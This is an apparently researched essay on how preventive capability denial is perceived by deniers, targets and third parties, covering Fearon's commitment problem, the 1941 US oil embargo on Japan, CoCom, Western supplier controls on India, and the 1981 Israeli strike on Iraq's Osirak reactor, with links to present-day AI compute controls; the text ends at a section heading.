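# How preventive capability denial is perceived, from counterproliferation strikes to compute controls

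## What preventive denial is and how states judge its intent

Capability denial is action meant to stop another state from gaining or keeping a capability, such as a nuclear weapon or the industry that could build one. It differs from punishing a state for something it has done and from defeating its forces in a war. Examples include the trade embargoes of the 1940s, the bombing of nuclear reactors, and the limits that the United States has placed since 2022 on sales of advanced computer chips to China. Nuclear programmes have drawn the most violence. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons between 1941 and the early 2010s, and describes about ten others that governments seriously considered and then dropped.

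Three parties judge an act of preventive denial. The denier is the state that acts, the target is the state it acts against, and third parties are all others whose judgement matters, such as allies, neutral governments, rival suppliers and international bodies. Deniers nearly always describe their acts as defensive, and targets usually call them aggression. Third parties have to decide whom to believe, and the denial's success can depend on them, since an embargo fails if they sell what the denier withholds.

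Some attacks are hard to classify as preventive denial. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi uranium enrichment plant. According to Fuhrmann, the strike was meant to punish Iraq for not complying fully with United Nations inspections, but it also set back one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium. Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr, during the war of the 1980s, were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. One act can serve several purposes, and the state responsible has reason to mention only the most respectable of them.

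### The forms of denial

The mildest form of preventive denial is refusing to sell. Governments do this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. For advanced AI, the controls fall mainly on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Compute controls limit who may buy, rent or use large amounts of computing power.

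Refusing to sell achieves little if another supplier steps in, so states that practice denial also try to control what others sell. They form groups of supplier states with common lists of restricted goods, press allies to pass matching laws, or claim authority over foreign products made with their own technology. Third parties then have to give up trade because of another state's fear, so they will look harder at whether that fear is justified.

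Covert sabotage comes next and includes planting faulty parts in a supply chain, malicious software, unattributed explosions and the killing of scientists. Overt strikes with aircraft or missiles are at the far end of the range. Officials use "counterproliferation" for coercive or military action of this kind against another state's weapons programme.

In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist Karl Mueller reserves "preventive attack" for armed force and related means such as cyberattacks, and excludes the "tools of normal peaceful competition". By his definition, sabotage and bombing are preventive attacks but an embargo is not, though all three are forms of capability denial. Mueller also identifies two properties that affect the response to an attack: how destructive and outrageous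 it is, and attribution, which means establishing, in private or in public, who carried it out. An attacker would like to do great damage without leaving a trace, but attacks small enough to hide or disown tend to have smaller effects.

How violent a measure is does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. A twenty-year embargo may harm a country more than a raid that wrecks one building. A target thinking about its future will consider its losses as well as the violence, so it may see hostility in a measure that the denier regards as ordinary trade policy.

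### Why a state might act before there is anything to fear

A pre-emptive attack is an attempt to strike first when the attacker believes an enemy attack is imminent. A preventive attack is made against a threat that may arise later, by an attacker who would rather fight sooner than later. The textbook cases are Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 for pre-emption and its 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor for prevention. Governments tend to blur the two because pre-emption has the better reputation. The US National Security Strategy of 2002, for example, used "preemptive" for attacks on threats that were still some way off. Capability denial is almost always preventive, because an attack with a weapon that does not yet exist cannot be imminent.

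James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of why a rational government might risk a war over such a weapon. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so for any war there should be some settlement that both sides would have preferred. Sometimes they cannot reach it because of a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

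In an invented example, a denier and its rival dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods. The denier has a 0.9 probability of winning if they fight now, but only 0.3 if they wait until the next period. A war settles the dispute for all remaining periods and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in each of them.

War now is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 to the denier. Under peace, the rival can offer at most 1 today, which is everything. In the next period, the rival could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it will accept no less, and the denier can get at most 0.4.

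| The denier's choice | This period | Next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Peace, rival grows unchecked | at most 1 | at most 0.4 | at most 1.4 |
| Peace, reliable limit on the rival | at most 1 | at most 0.8 | at most 1.8 |

The rival also does badly. Its expected payoff from a war now is zero, because it has a one-in-ten chance of winning 2 and loses 0.2 by fighting. It would rather promise the denier 0.7 of next period's prize than fight. But once it has grown strong, keeping that promise would leave it with 0.3, while fighting would bring it 0.6, so the denier can predict that it would break the promise.

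In the last row of the table, a reliable limit on the rival keeps the denier's later chance of victory at 0.7. The rival could then expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a later war, so the denier could get as much as 0.8 in that period and would do better with peace than with war. In this example, any limit that keeps the denier's later chance above 0.5 makes a deal possible.

Fearon's own model has no last period. The declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift in power, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. Attacking early is therefore rational if the declining state expects to lose enough power relative to the cost of fighting.

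In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is strong. He stresses that it need not expect an attack, and neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other. The denier can therefore act from real fear while the target correctly sees that denial is meant to keep it weak in every later negotiation.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and wars over strategically valuable concessions all stem from large, rapid shifts in power. Powell adds that a state may also go to war when deterring an attack would cost more than the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat.

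Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* sets out Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's objection to applying this reasoning to weapons programmes. If everyone can see a state investing in a weapon that will take years to arrive, its rivals can threaten to attack before the weapon is ready, so the state has no reason to begin. On their account, a preventive war over an arms programme therefore requires uncertainty about what the rival is building. Iran's insistence that its nuclear programme is peaceful does not remove this uncertainty, since Iran would insist on this whether or not it were true. A denier that is unsure may attack a programme that was never going to produce a weapon.

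The same model also suggests two remedies. The first is denial by agreement, which is possible in principle. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit its own new strength, if others can rely on the limit, because this may spare it an attack. The second is restraint, a strong state's credible commitment not to use its lead to threaten a rival's survival. Restraint is harder to arrange because the weaker side must trust a decision that the stronger side could reverse.

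Some writers on AI expect a more extreme shift in power than any in this literature. Superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. If leaders came to believe this, the left-hand side of Fearon's inequality would become very large, but the cost of war between nuclear powers is also very large. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They judged the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms, but thought it more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

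### Safety or dominance

A state would stop a dangerous rival from arming whether it wanted only to be safe or wanted to dominate that rival, so the target cannot infer its motive from an embargo or a strike alone.

Political scientists call the underlying difficulty the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates it with the British and German navies before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Grey concluded that only Germany's navy was threatening. But the Germans knew that British ships could reach their colonies and trade in any quarrel. Britain needed a large fleet to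 protect its shipping, and a fleet that large threatened other states whatever the British intended.

Denial makes the dilemma worse by preventing the target from arming in response, which it could do if its rival were only building ships. Jervis observes that a state which is safe because it is stronger than most others has "a base from which it can exploit others", and that those others have little leverage to hold it to good behaviour. Even a target that believes the denier's present assurances has to consider the next government, because, as Jervis says of decision makers generally, they cannot bind themselves or their successors to the same path. The commitment problem therefore affects both states, since the target cannot commit to restraint once it is strong, nor can the denier if it succeeds in keeping the target weak.

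How early a state acts depends partly on how much it would suffer if it trusted another state wrongly. Jervis writes that after the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could safely wait until an aggressor had shown itself. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not take that risk. Its chancellor, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of smaller states, a doctrine Britain rejected.

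Deniers read intentions into the programmes they fear. Fuhrmann finds that states rarely attack nuclear facilities unless they have a history of violent conflict with the owner, and that every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor but not Algeria's, although Algeria may also have wanted the bomb. Fuhrmann attributes Israel's restraint toward Algeria partly to the absence of a major war between the two countries. The target in such a case can fairly complain that the denier objects to who it is as much as to what it is building.

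Both sides also make predictable errors. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis drew on diplomatic history and laboratory psychology for a list of them, and several bear directly on denial:

- Decision makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are.
- A state that is not trying to hide its intentions tends to assume that others perceive them accurately. A denier that knows it wants only safety may think this obvious.
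- When another state does something unwelcome, people usually put it down to that state's own motives and overlook the possibility that it is reacting to them.
- People see other governments as more centralised and coordinated than they are, so a target may find a single plan behind the separate acts of a ministry, a legislature and a few companies.

Jervis allows that suspicion can still be sensible, because a government may prefer the risk of an unnecessary quarrel to the risk of trusting an enemy if the second mistake would do it much more harm. His examples also show that evidence can fit two explanations for a long time. In 1940 the British and Norwegians saw German ships heading towards Norway and took this to confirm their belief that Germany meant to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which Germany then carried out.

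A denier that wants to reassure its target must therefore do something a state bent on dominance would be unwilling to do, such as accepting limits on its own forces or supplying a civilian version of the technology it withholds. Verbal assurances will have little effect. Mueller advises that when a state's words and actions diverge, its actions should be expected to matter more, and that foreign audiences can nearly always find something to fit the suspicions they already hold.

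### The legal baseline

The basic rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, in force since 1945, which forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. There are two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise military action under Article 42, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs.

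Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 allows a state to act before an attack has begun. Those who think it does usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed on the US side of the Niagara River in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to Lawfare, the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the principle, and the two men agreed to differ about the facts. Some scholars doubt that they settled on any requirement of imminence, but governments and lawyers still cite the exchange to argue that a state may use proportionate force against an imminent threat.

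A reactor years away from yielding a bomb does not meet this test, so bombing it is normally unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised the attack. Some lawyers have proposed a looser standard, under which a state could strike when it is about to lose its last chance to stop a threat, even if the threat is still distant. This standard has not been generally accepted. It would favour states that want to practise denial, because a state in relative decline always has reason to think that acting later will be harder.

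Refusing to sell is normally lawful, because no general rule obliges one state to trade with another. The UN Charter also separates the interruption of economic relations, in Article 41, from armed action, in Article 42. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat the US trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. But it found that the embargo broke a commercial treaty between the two countries, so a state can give up this freedom by treaty. Efforts to control what foreign companies sell are more contentious, because the denying state is claiming authority outside its own territory.

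Sabotage has the least settled legal status. Destroying machinery inside another country violates its sovereignty and may amount to a use of force, but states have not agreed how much damage, especially damage by software, counts as one. Few rulings address the question because saboteurs rarely admit responsibility.

Political judgement partly follows the law. Patrick Sullivan, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, draws on his colleague Scott Silverstone to argue that prevention does a state more political damage than pre-emption does. If the threat is not imminent, other ways of dealing with it remain, and onlookers will ask why the attacker did not use them. They may then conclude that the attacker is untrustworthy or dangerous. Silverstone calls the result the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

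### Four questions and the evidence for answering them

The same four questions apply to an embargo, a computer virus and an air raid:

- What did the denier claim to be doing?
- How did the target read it?
- How did third parties read it?
- What followed?

The last of these includes escalation, meaning a response that is more violent, wider in scope or aimed at new kinds of target. It also includes quieter results, such as a programme that stopped, moved underground or grew.

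Public statements are the easiest evidence to find and often the weakest. Fearon uses a formal model to show why. If a state can announce anything without penalty, it will announce whatever serves it best. Its rival knows this and, in the model, makes the same demand regardless of the announcement. Leaders also distort the truth to look like the injured party. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany was backing Austria, partly because he expected the truth to make Germany look like the aggressor to the British public and to the Social Democrats at home.

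Votes in the Security Council or another international body are somewhat better evidence of a government's view, since they put it on record, but governments trade votes and the wording is often a compromise. Retaliation depends on capacity as well as anger, so a weak target may regard a strike as outright aggression and still not respond.

Changes to the target's programme are better evidence of how much danger the target thought it was in, if one knows what it had planned before. The denier's own explanation of those changes is unreliable. Jervis found that people overestimate their own influence when others do what they want, and blame the other side's nature when others do not. A denier will therefore tend to take credit if the programme slows and to see proof of bad intent if it speeds up.

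Internal records are the best evidence of what leaders believed, but they tend to become available late, and sometimes only because a government has fallen. Much of what is known about Iraq's response to the 1981 strike, for example, came to light after the US invasion of 2003.

Condemnation needs particularly careful interpretation, because a government may condemn an attack that it privately welcomes. It may want to preserve the rule against such attacks in case it becomes a target, or its voters, allies or oil suppliers may expect a protest. Silence is no easier to interpret. Few leaders criticised Israel after it bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Fuhrmann notes that some observers took this for secret approval. But governments would also have kept quiet if they were unsure what had happened or saw nothing to gain by speaking.

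States considering preventive denial have to take public condemnation into account, whatever its motives. In the 1980s India planned and then abandoned a raid on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Fuhrmann reports that one reason was Indian officials' fear that "the international community would condemn us".

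## Embargoes and supplier clubs, 1941 to 1998

States have responded very differently when others refused to sell to them. Japan went to war about four months after the United States stopped selling it oil. The Soviet Union put up with Western limits on its technology imports for more than forty years. India could not buy the nuclear supplies, supercomputers and rocket technology it wanted, so it developed its own.

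### Oil for Japan, 1941

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, invaded the rest of China in 1937 and allied itself with Germany and Italy in September 1940. The US government responded by restricting trade in stages (Record 2009, *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*). In January 1940 it ended its commercial treaty with Japan. That July it restricted aviation gasoline and some scrap iron, and over the next six months it extended the restrictions to all other scrap, iron ore, steel and copper. It kept selling Japan other oil because President Roosevelt thought a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs.

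In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina, within reach of the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt then froze Japanese assets in the United States, so Japanese buyers needed an export licence for American goods and a second permit to spend their dollars. The Roosevelt administration's *Order Freezing Japanese and Chinese Assets in the United States* (1941) gives its aim as preventing trade and finance "harmful to national defense and American interests".

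Roosevelt privately called the freeze a noose that he would jerk now and then, and he expected oil to keep flowing in smaller amounts. But officials in the State and Treasury departments, including Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson, refused every application. Roosevelt found out in August and let the refusals stand. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets.

Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States. Record estimates that Japan's stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal consumption, and substantially less if it mounted a major campaign. Japanese planners were more pessimistic. On 6 September, when the government's leaders met before the emperor at an Imperial Conference, Planning Board head Suzuki warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed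 civilians (Suzuki 1941, *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*).

The cut-off had surprised Japan's leaders. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a Japanese account written after the war, reports that they had earlier put the chance of a complete economic break at fifty-fifty or lower. On 6 September they adopted a policy in which they complained of "aggressive actions" by the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, and described a possible war as one of "self-existence and self-defense". They would decide on war if diplomacy had not produced results by early October.

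*Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941) argued that delay could be disastrous. Japan was using up its oil every day, while the United States was arming so quickly that by late 1942 Japan would struggle to oppose it. A declining state in the commitment problem reasons the same way, but here the target of denial had the incentive to strike early. Nagano admitted that Japan could not invade the United States or break its will to fight. He hoped to seize the resources of Southeast Asia quickly and hold out.

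Third parties disagreed about American policy. *No Oil for Japan*, a wire report from early August 1941, said that most diplomatic observers in Washington saw the embargo as a demand that Japan stop expanding, backed by readiness for a showdown. Sir Robert Craigie, the British ambassador in Tokyo, worried that the Americans were too rigid. In October he cabled London that the Americans were playing for time and that it would be foolish to miss the chance of a settlement with a more moderate Japanese cabinet.

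The Americans wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw from Indochina and China before trade resumed. According to the minutes of a ministers' meeting on 12 October, War Minister Tojo called the stationing of troops overseas the greatest difficulty and said that accepting the American demands would of course solve it. Prime Minister Konoye preferred to keep negotiating and said he could not take responsibility for a war. He resigned four days later, and Tojo replaced him.

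Sand's *Desperate Measures* (2020) recounts that in the summer of 1941 a new government institute wargamed a conflict with the United States over Southeast Asian oil and told the cabinet, which included Tojo, that Japan could not win. Sand argues that economic isolation makes a state at war more likely to gamble, either because shortages leave it with few options or because its leaders fear losing public support without some compensating gain. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, mainly to protect its conquest of Southeast Asia from the American fleet.

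Scholars disagree about what the US government intended. In Record's account, hardline officials turned a partial embargo into a total one. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy, dating from just after the First World War, of keeping Japan dependent on American oil. The political scientist Dale Copeland holds that Roosevelt kept the sanctions in place because Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, and he needed the Soviet Union to survive against Hitler.

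They also disagree about how far the embargo caused the war. Record blames Japanese aggression first and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, but he also thinks the embargo provoked Japan and that sanctions this severe can be "tantamount to an act of war". The October minutes support a position between these. The occupation of China blocked a settlement, and the two governments had been arguing about it well before the oil stopped. The embargo gave Japanese leaders a deadline to resolve the argument before they lost the ability to fight.

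### Copeland's argument about future trade

Liberal theorists generally expect trade to prevent war because both sides would lose by fighting. Many realists expect it to cause conflict because dependence makes a state vulnerable. Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that either can happen, depending on how much trade a state expects in the future. Copeland debated the book with three reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016).

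In Copeland's example, a state without trade has an economy of 100 units. Trade raises this to 110, but the state also specialises, so a later cut-off would reduce its economy to 85. Copeland counts the full drop of 25 as the state's dependence, whereas liberals would count only the gain of 10 and realists only the loss of 15 from the original 100.

To extend the example, suppose the state's leaders think a war would leave them with the equivalent of 95. If p is the probability that trade continues, peace is worth 110p + 85(1 − p), or 85 + 25p, which is more than 95 only if p is above 0.4. Two states with identical trade today could therefore make opposite choices if only one trusts its supplier. A modest restriction can be dangerous if the target thinks it is the first of many, and by July 1941 Japan had experienced eighteen months of such restrictions.

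In the roundtable, the political scientist Patrick Shea objected that if expectations about trade drive states to war, Japan should have attacked before the embargo, because afterwards it had hardly any trade left to lose. He also argued that a state that loses its trade can rebuild the industries it gave up and return to its original economic position.

Copeland replied that governments try diplomacy first. Japan made three attempts in 1941 to get the sanctions relaxed, and moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent. Copeland also argued that an economy that returns to its earlier level of 100 in five years is still worse placed if its rivals have reached 120 or 130 by then. This second reply depends on his assumption that leaders care only about their state's long-term security, so relative position matters more to them than living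 standards.

Benjamin Fordham's criticisms are harder to answer. Copeland claims support from 86.7 percent of his cases, but he selected periods that ended in a crisis or war, so they cannot show how often states with poor trade prospects stay at peace. Fordham also points out that assassinations and other pressures had helped fill Japan's government with uncompromising men, and that different leaders might have chosen differently. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) adds that such theories do not explain where expectations about trade come from.

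### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950. The United States and its allies used it to agree on which goods they would not sell to communist countries. It was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish members. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described how it worked in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report.

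CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Members agreed to ban sales of some of the industrial goods, limit the quantities sold of others, and monitor how buyers used the rest. A firm could seek an exception to the embargo, but the members' representatives in Paris had to approve it unanimously. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958. It stood at about 150 for most of the 1970s.

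Soviet leaders described Western controls as economic warfare. In *Economic Problems of Socialism in the USSR* (1952), Stalin wrote that the Western powers had imposed a blockade to strangle the socialist countries, and that it had only pushed them into building a market of their own. He was writing as a propagandist, so his claim that the blockade had helped is suspect. In later decades the Soviet government bought what Western technology it could legally and sought more through front companies and a large espionage programme, which suggests that it wanted what CoCom withheld.

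CoCom's controls caused no crisis comparable to that of 1941. The Soviet Union had its own oil, metals and arms industry, and little trade with the West to lose. Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe in 1949 was only about $1.8 billion. The controls could slow Soviet progress in some technologies but could not bring the Soviet armed forces to a halt by a predictable date.

The costs fell more visibly on the allies, who gave up sales. At first the United States could use aid to press them, and its aid to Western Europe came to $6.3 billion in 1949. The Battle Act, a US law, provided for ending aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc, but no president ever cut off aid under it. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid.

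American officials were the strictest about other countries' sales, yet American firms requested about half of the exceptions. In 1977 CoCom rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days, but American reviews often took much longer. The United States also required foreign firms to obtain a licence before reselling American products, a claim to authority abroad that it has since extended to advanced chips.

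Some French officials suspected that members blocked sales of products they could not yet make themselves. American executives believed that European and Japanese firms were breaking the rules, though the Office of Technology Assessment found mostly circumstantial or anecdotal evidence for this. In 1978 President Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. A French firm took the contract, and Carter reversed his decision the following year.

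The worst quarrel was over American controls outside CoCom. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European firms from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, West German and Italian governments backed their companies in defying him, and he lifted the ban that November.

Even so, allied governments thought CoCom was worth keeping. West German officials called it necessary, and Japan could cite the committee's lists to refuse a sale to China or the Soviet Union without giving offence. CoCom disbanded in March 1994. According to *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with Russia as a founding member.

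### India after 1974

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear exports. One of them was the Soviet Union, the main target of CoCom, which was now also restricting exports to others. In 1992 the group began to require most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. India refused because it wanted to keep the option of building weapons.

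Restrictions soon reached goods that India wanted for civilian purposes. In the mid-1980s it tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. The US government refused, according to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*. The Indian government created C-DAC, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, in 1988 to build such a machine at home. The United States later allowed the sale of a Cray, the leading American make, for forecasting. But *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints a March 1993 news report that another Cray, worth $10 million, was still in its Wisconsin factory because of fears about nuclear weapons.

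C-DAC delivered its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) gives the cost as 370 million rupees, when one advanced Cray could cost 300 million. The Americans had barred the use of Crays in nuclear and space research, so the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (India's main nuclear weapons laboratory) and a defence research group also built supercomputers. Denial thus encouraged its intended targets to learn how to make the machines.

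When the company later offered more advanced Crays in India, C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, was suspicious of that too. "They don't want the supercomputer industry to develop here," he said of the Americans in Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. Bhatkar was defending his own sales against a competitor, but his reaction also shows that even after the policy behind a refusal to sell has changed, the target may read a new offer as another attempt to keep it dependent.

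In 1991 India agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, from the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make them. The US government objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier states that restricts missile exports, and in 1992 imposed sanctions on both sides. Indian officials replied that such engines were poorly suited to missiles because the fuel must be kept extremely cold, so it cannot be stored in a rocket ready for launch. Under American pressure, Russia agreed in 1993 to supply engines but not the technology. India started its own programme and first successfully flew an Indian-made cryogenic engine in January 2014.

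Many Indians came to see these refusals as discrimination by countries that kept the same technologies for themselves. The best-known phrase for this grievance, "nuclear apartheid", comes from *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), in which an adviser to India's prime minister defended the five nuclear tests India had carried out that May. Singh's complaint was narrower than the phrase suggests. He attacked an order in which five states could keep nuclear weapons and their allies could rely on them for protection, while India was expected to have neither weapons nor protection. The essay does not mention supercomputers, rocket engines or supplier groups.

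Singh's case is partly about equality and partly about security. He asks why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they make their other owners safer. The states party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had extended it indefinitely in 1995, which in his view permanently legitimised the five arsenals. He also accuses China of helping Pakistan's nuclear programme and the United States of failing to stop it. To Singh, a rule that restrained India but not its rivals' suppliers was making India less safe. He was writing to justify the tests, but his argument was consistent with India's long refusal to sign the treaty.

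India's first and second rounds of nuclear tests were 24 years apart. Supplier controls may have slowed its weapons programme in that time, though Singh attributes the gap to Indian restraint. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its inspection rule, although India had neither given up its weapons nor joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Why only Japan went to war

| | Japan | Soviet bloc | India |
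|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the denied goods | Essential to the armed forces and industry | Useful for modernisation | Important to particular programmes |
| Substitutes | Mainly oilfields it would have to conquer | Domestic production, neutral suppliers, espionage | Domestic development over several years |
| At war when denial began | Yes, in China | No | No |
| Denier kept the capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

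In all three cases the suppliers kept for themselves what they withheld from others, so that inequality cannot explain why only Japan fought, though it helps explain the targets' complaints. Indian leaders objected most strongly to unequal treatment, yet India responded peacefully. Inequality seems to have produced lasting resentment and a desire for self-sufficiency, but on its own it gave India no reason to attack a supplier.

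The other differences all pushed Japan towards war. Japan could not quickly develop a substitute for oil, but it could seize oil with the forces it already had. It was also fighting in China, which used up fuel and made the American terms much harder to accept, because regaining the oil supply meant abandoning conquests for which Japanese soldiers had died. Only one of the three cases ended in war, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference mattered.

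Time probably mattered as well. Soviet and Indian leaders could respond to denial over decades, and a failed engine or an outdated computer did not threaten to disarm them. Japan's leaders believed they had only months to decide, and that each month of negotiation left them less oil for the war they would have to fight if talks failed.

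## The 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor and what it changed

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused but offered a research reactor that was much less suited to making plutonium, and Iraq accepted. Israel bombed the reactor, which the French called Osirak, on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. Governments and scholars still argue about whether the raid kept Iraq from getting a bomb or persuaded it to try to build one.

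### The reactor and its safeguards

Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, and a bomb needs only a few kilograms of it. Osirak's fuel was a separate risk because it could be used directly in a weapon. It was enriched to 93 percent uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. France later tried to substitute Caramel, a less enriched fuel that could not be used in a weapon. Iraq refused, and about 12 kilograms of the original fuel arrived in 1980.

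Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and may have civilian nuclear technology in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance, was to inspect Osirak every two to four weeks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by former US official Bennett Ramberg, French staff would manage the reactor until 1989, cameras would watch the core, and France would withhold new fuel if Iraq misused the reactor. The National Security Archive, an American research group, reports in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021) that French officials also told the United States about secret precautions, such as irradiating the fuel in advance to make it harder to use in a weapon.

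Estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have made by cheating varied widely. The political scientist Dan Reiter collected several in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). The last column below assumes 5 kilograms per bomb, which would be enough only for a very sophisticated design.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
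| Israel | about 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | about 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | about 1 kg | 5 years |

The CIA thought Iraq could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium, but would struggle to do so unnoticed. According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on site. He concludes that the technicians or the IAEA would probably have caught Iraq, and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

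Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who thought Iraq could evade inspection. After an Iranian air raid in late 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months, saying the site was unsafe. But some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Israel had better grounds for suspecting Iraq's motives. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973 and refused to recognise it. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, called the purchase of the French reactors "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

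### Sabotage and two air raids

Israel complained to France in 1977 and later leaked alarming accounts of the project to the press. In April 1979, explosions at a warehouse on the French coast damaged the reactor core, which was waiting to be shipped. Ramberg attributes the explosions and the killing of three scientists to Israel. Reiter agrees about the explosions but says only that Israeli agents may have been behind the killings. France and Iraq continued the project despite the pressure and attacks.

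Iran was the first to bomb the site. According to Fuhrmann, Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1977, but Iran was not interested. That changed when Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and on 30 September two Iranian jets bombed the research centre. Unredacted's *When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012) cites witnesses who saw two bombs bounce off the reactor's dome, and a CIA report that "only secondary buildings were hit". Most of the roughly 400 French staff working on the reactor left Iraq.

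Two weeks later Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, asked his security cabinet to approve a strike. Ramberg recounts that the deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb and predicted serious political damage. Begin replied that there would be no other Holocaust in this century, and the cabinet approved the strike.

The American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, had been warning Washington since the summer of 1980 that Israel might attack. In December he told Begin that a hasty attack would badly damage the prospects for peace in the Middle East. His warnings to Washington apparently never reached the Reagan administration, which took office the next month, and the raid surprised it.

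Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel said it had chosen a Sunday to spare the foreign staff. The strike came before the reactor was loaded with fuel, so Iraq still had its weapons-grade uranium.

### The Begin doctrine

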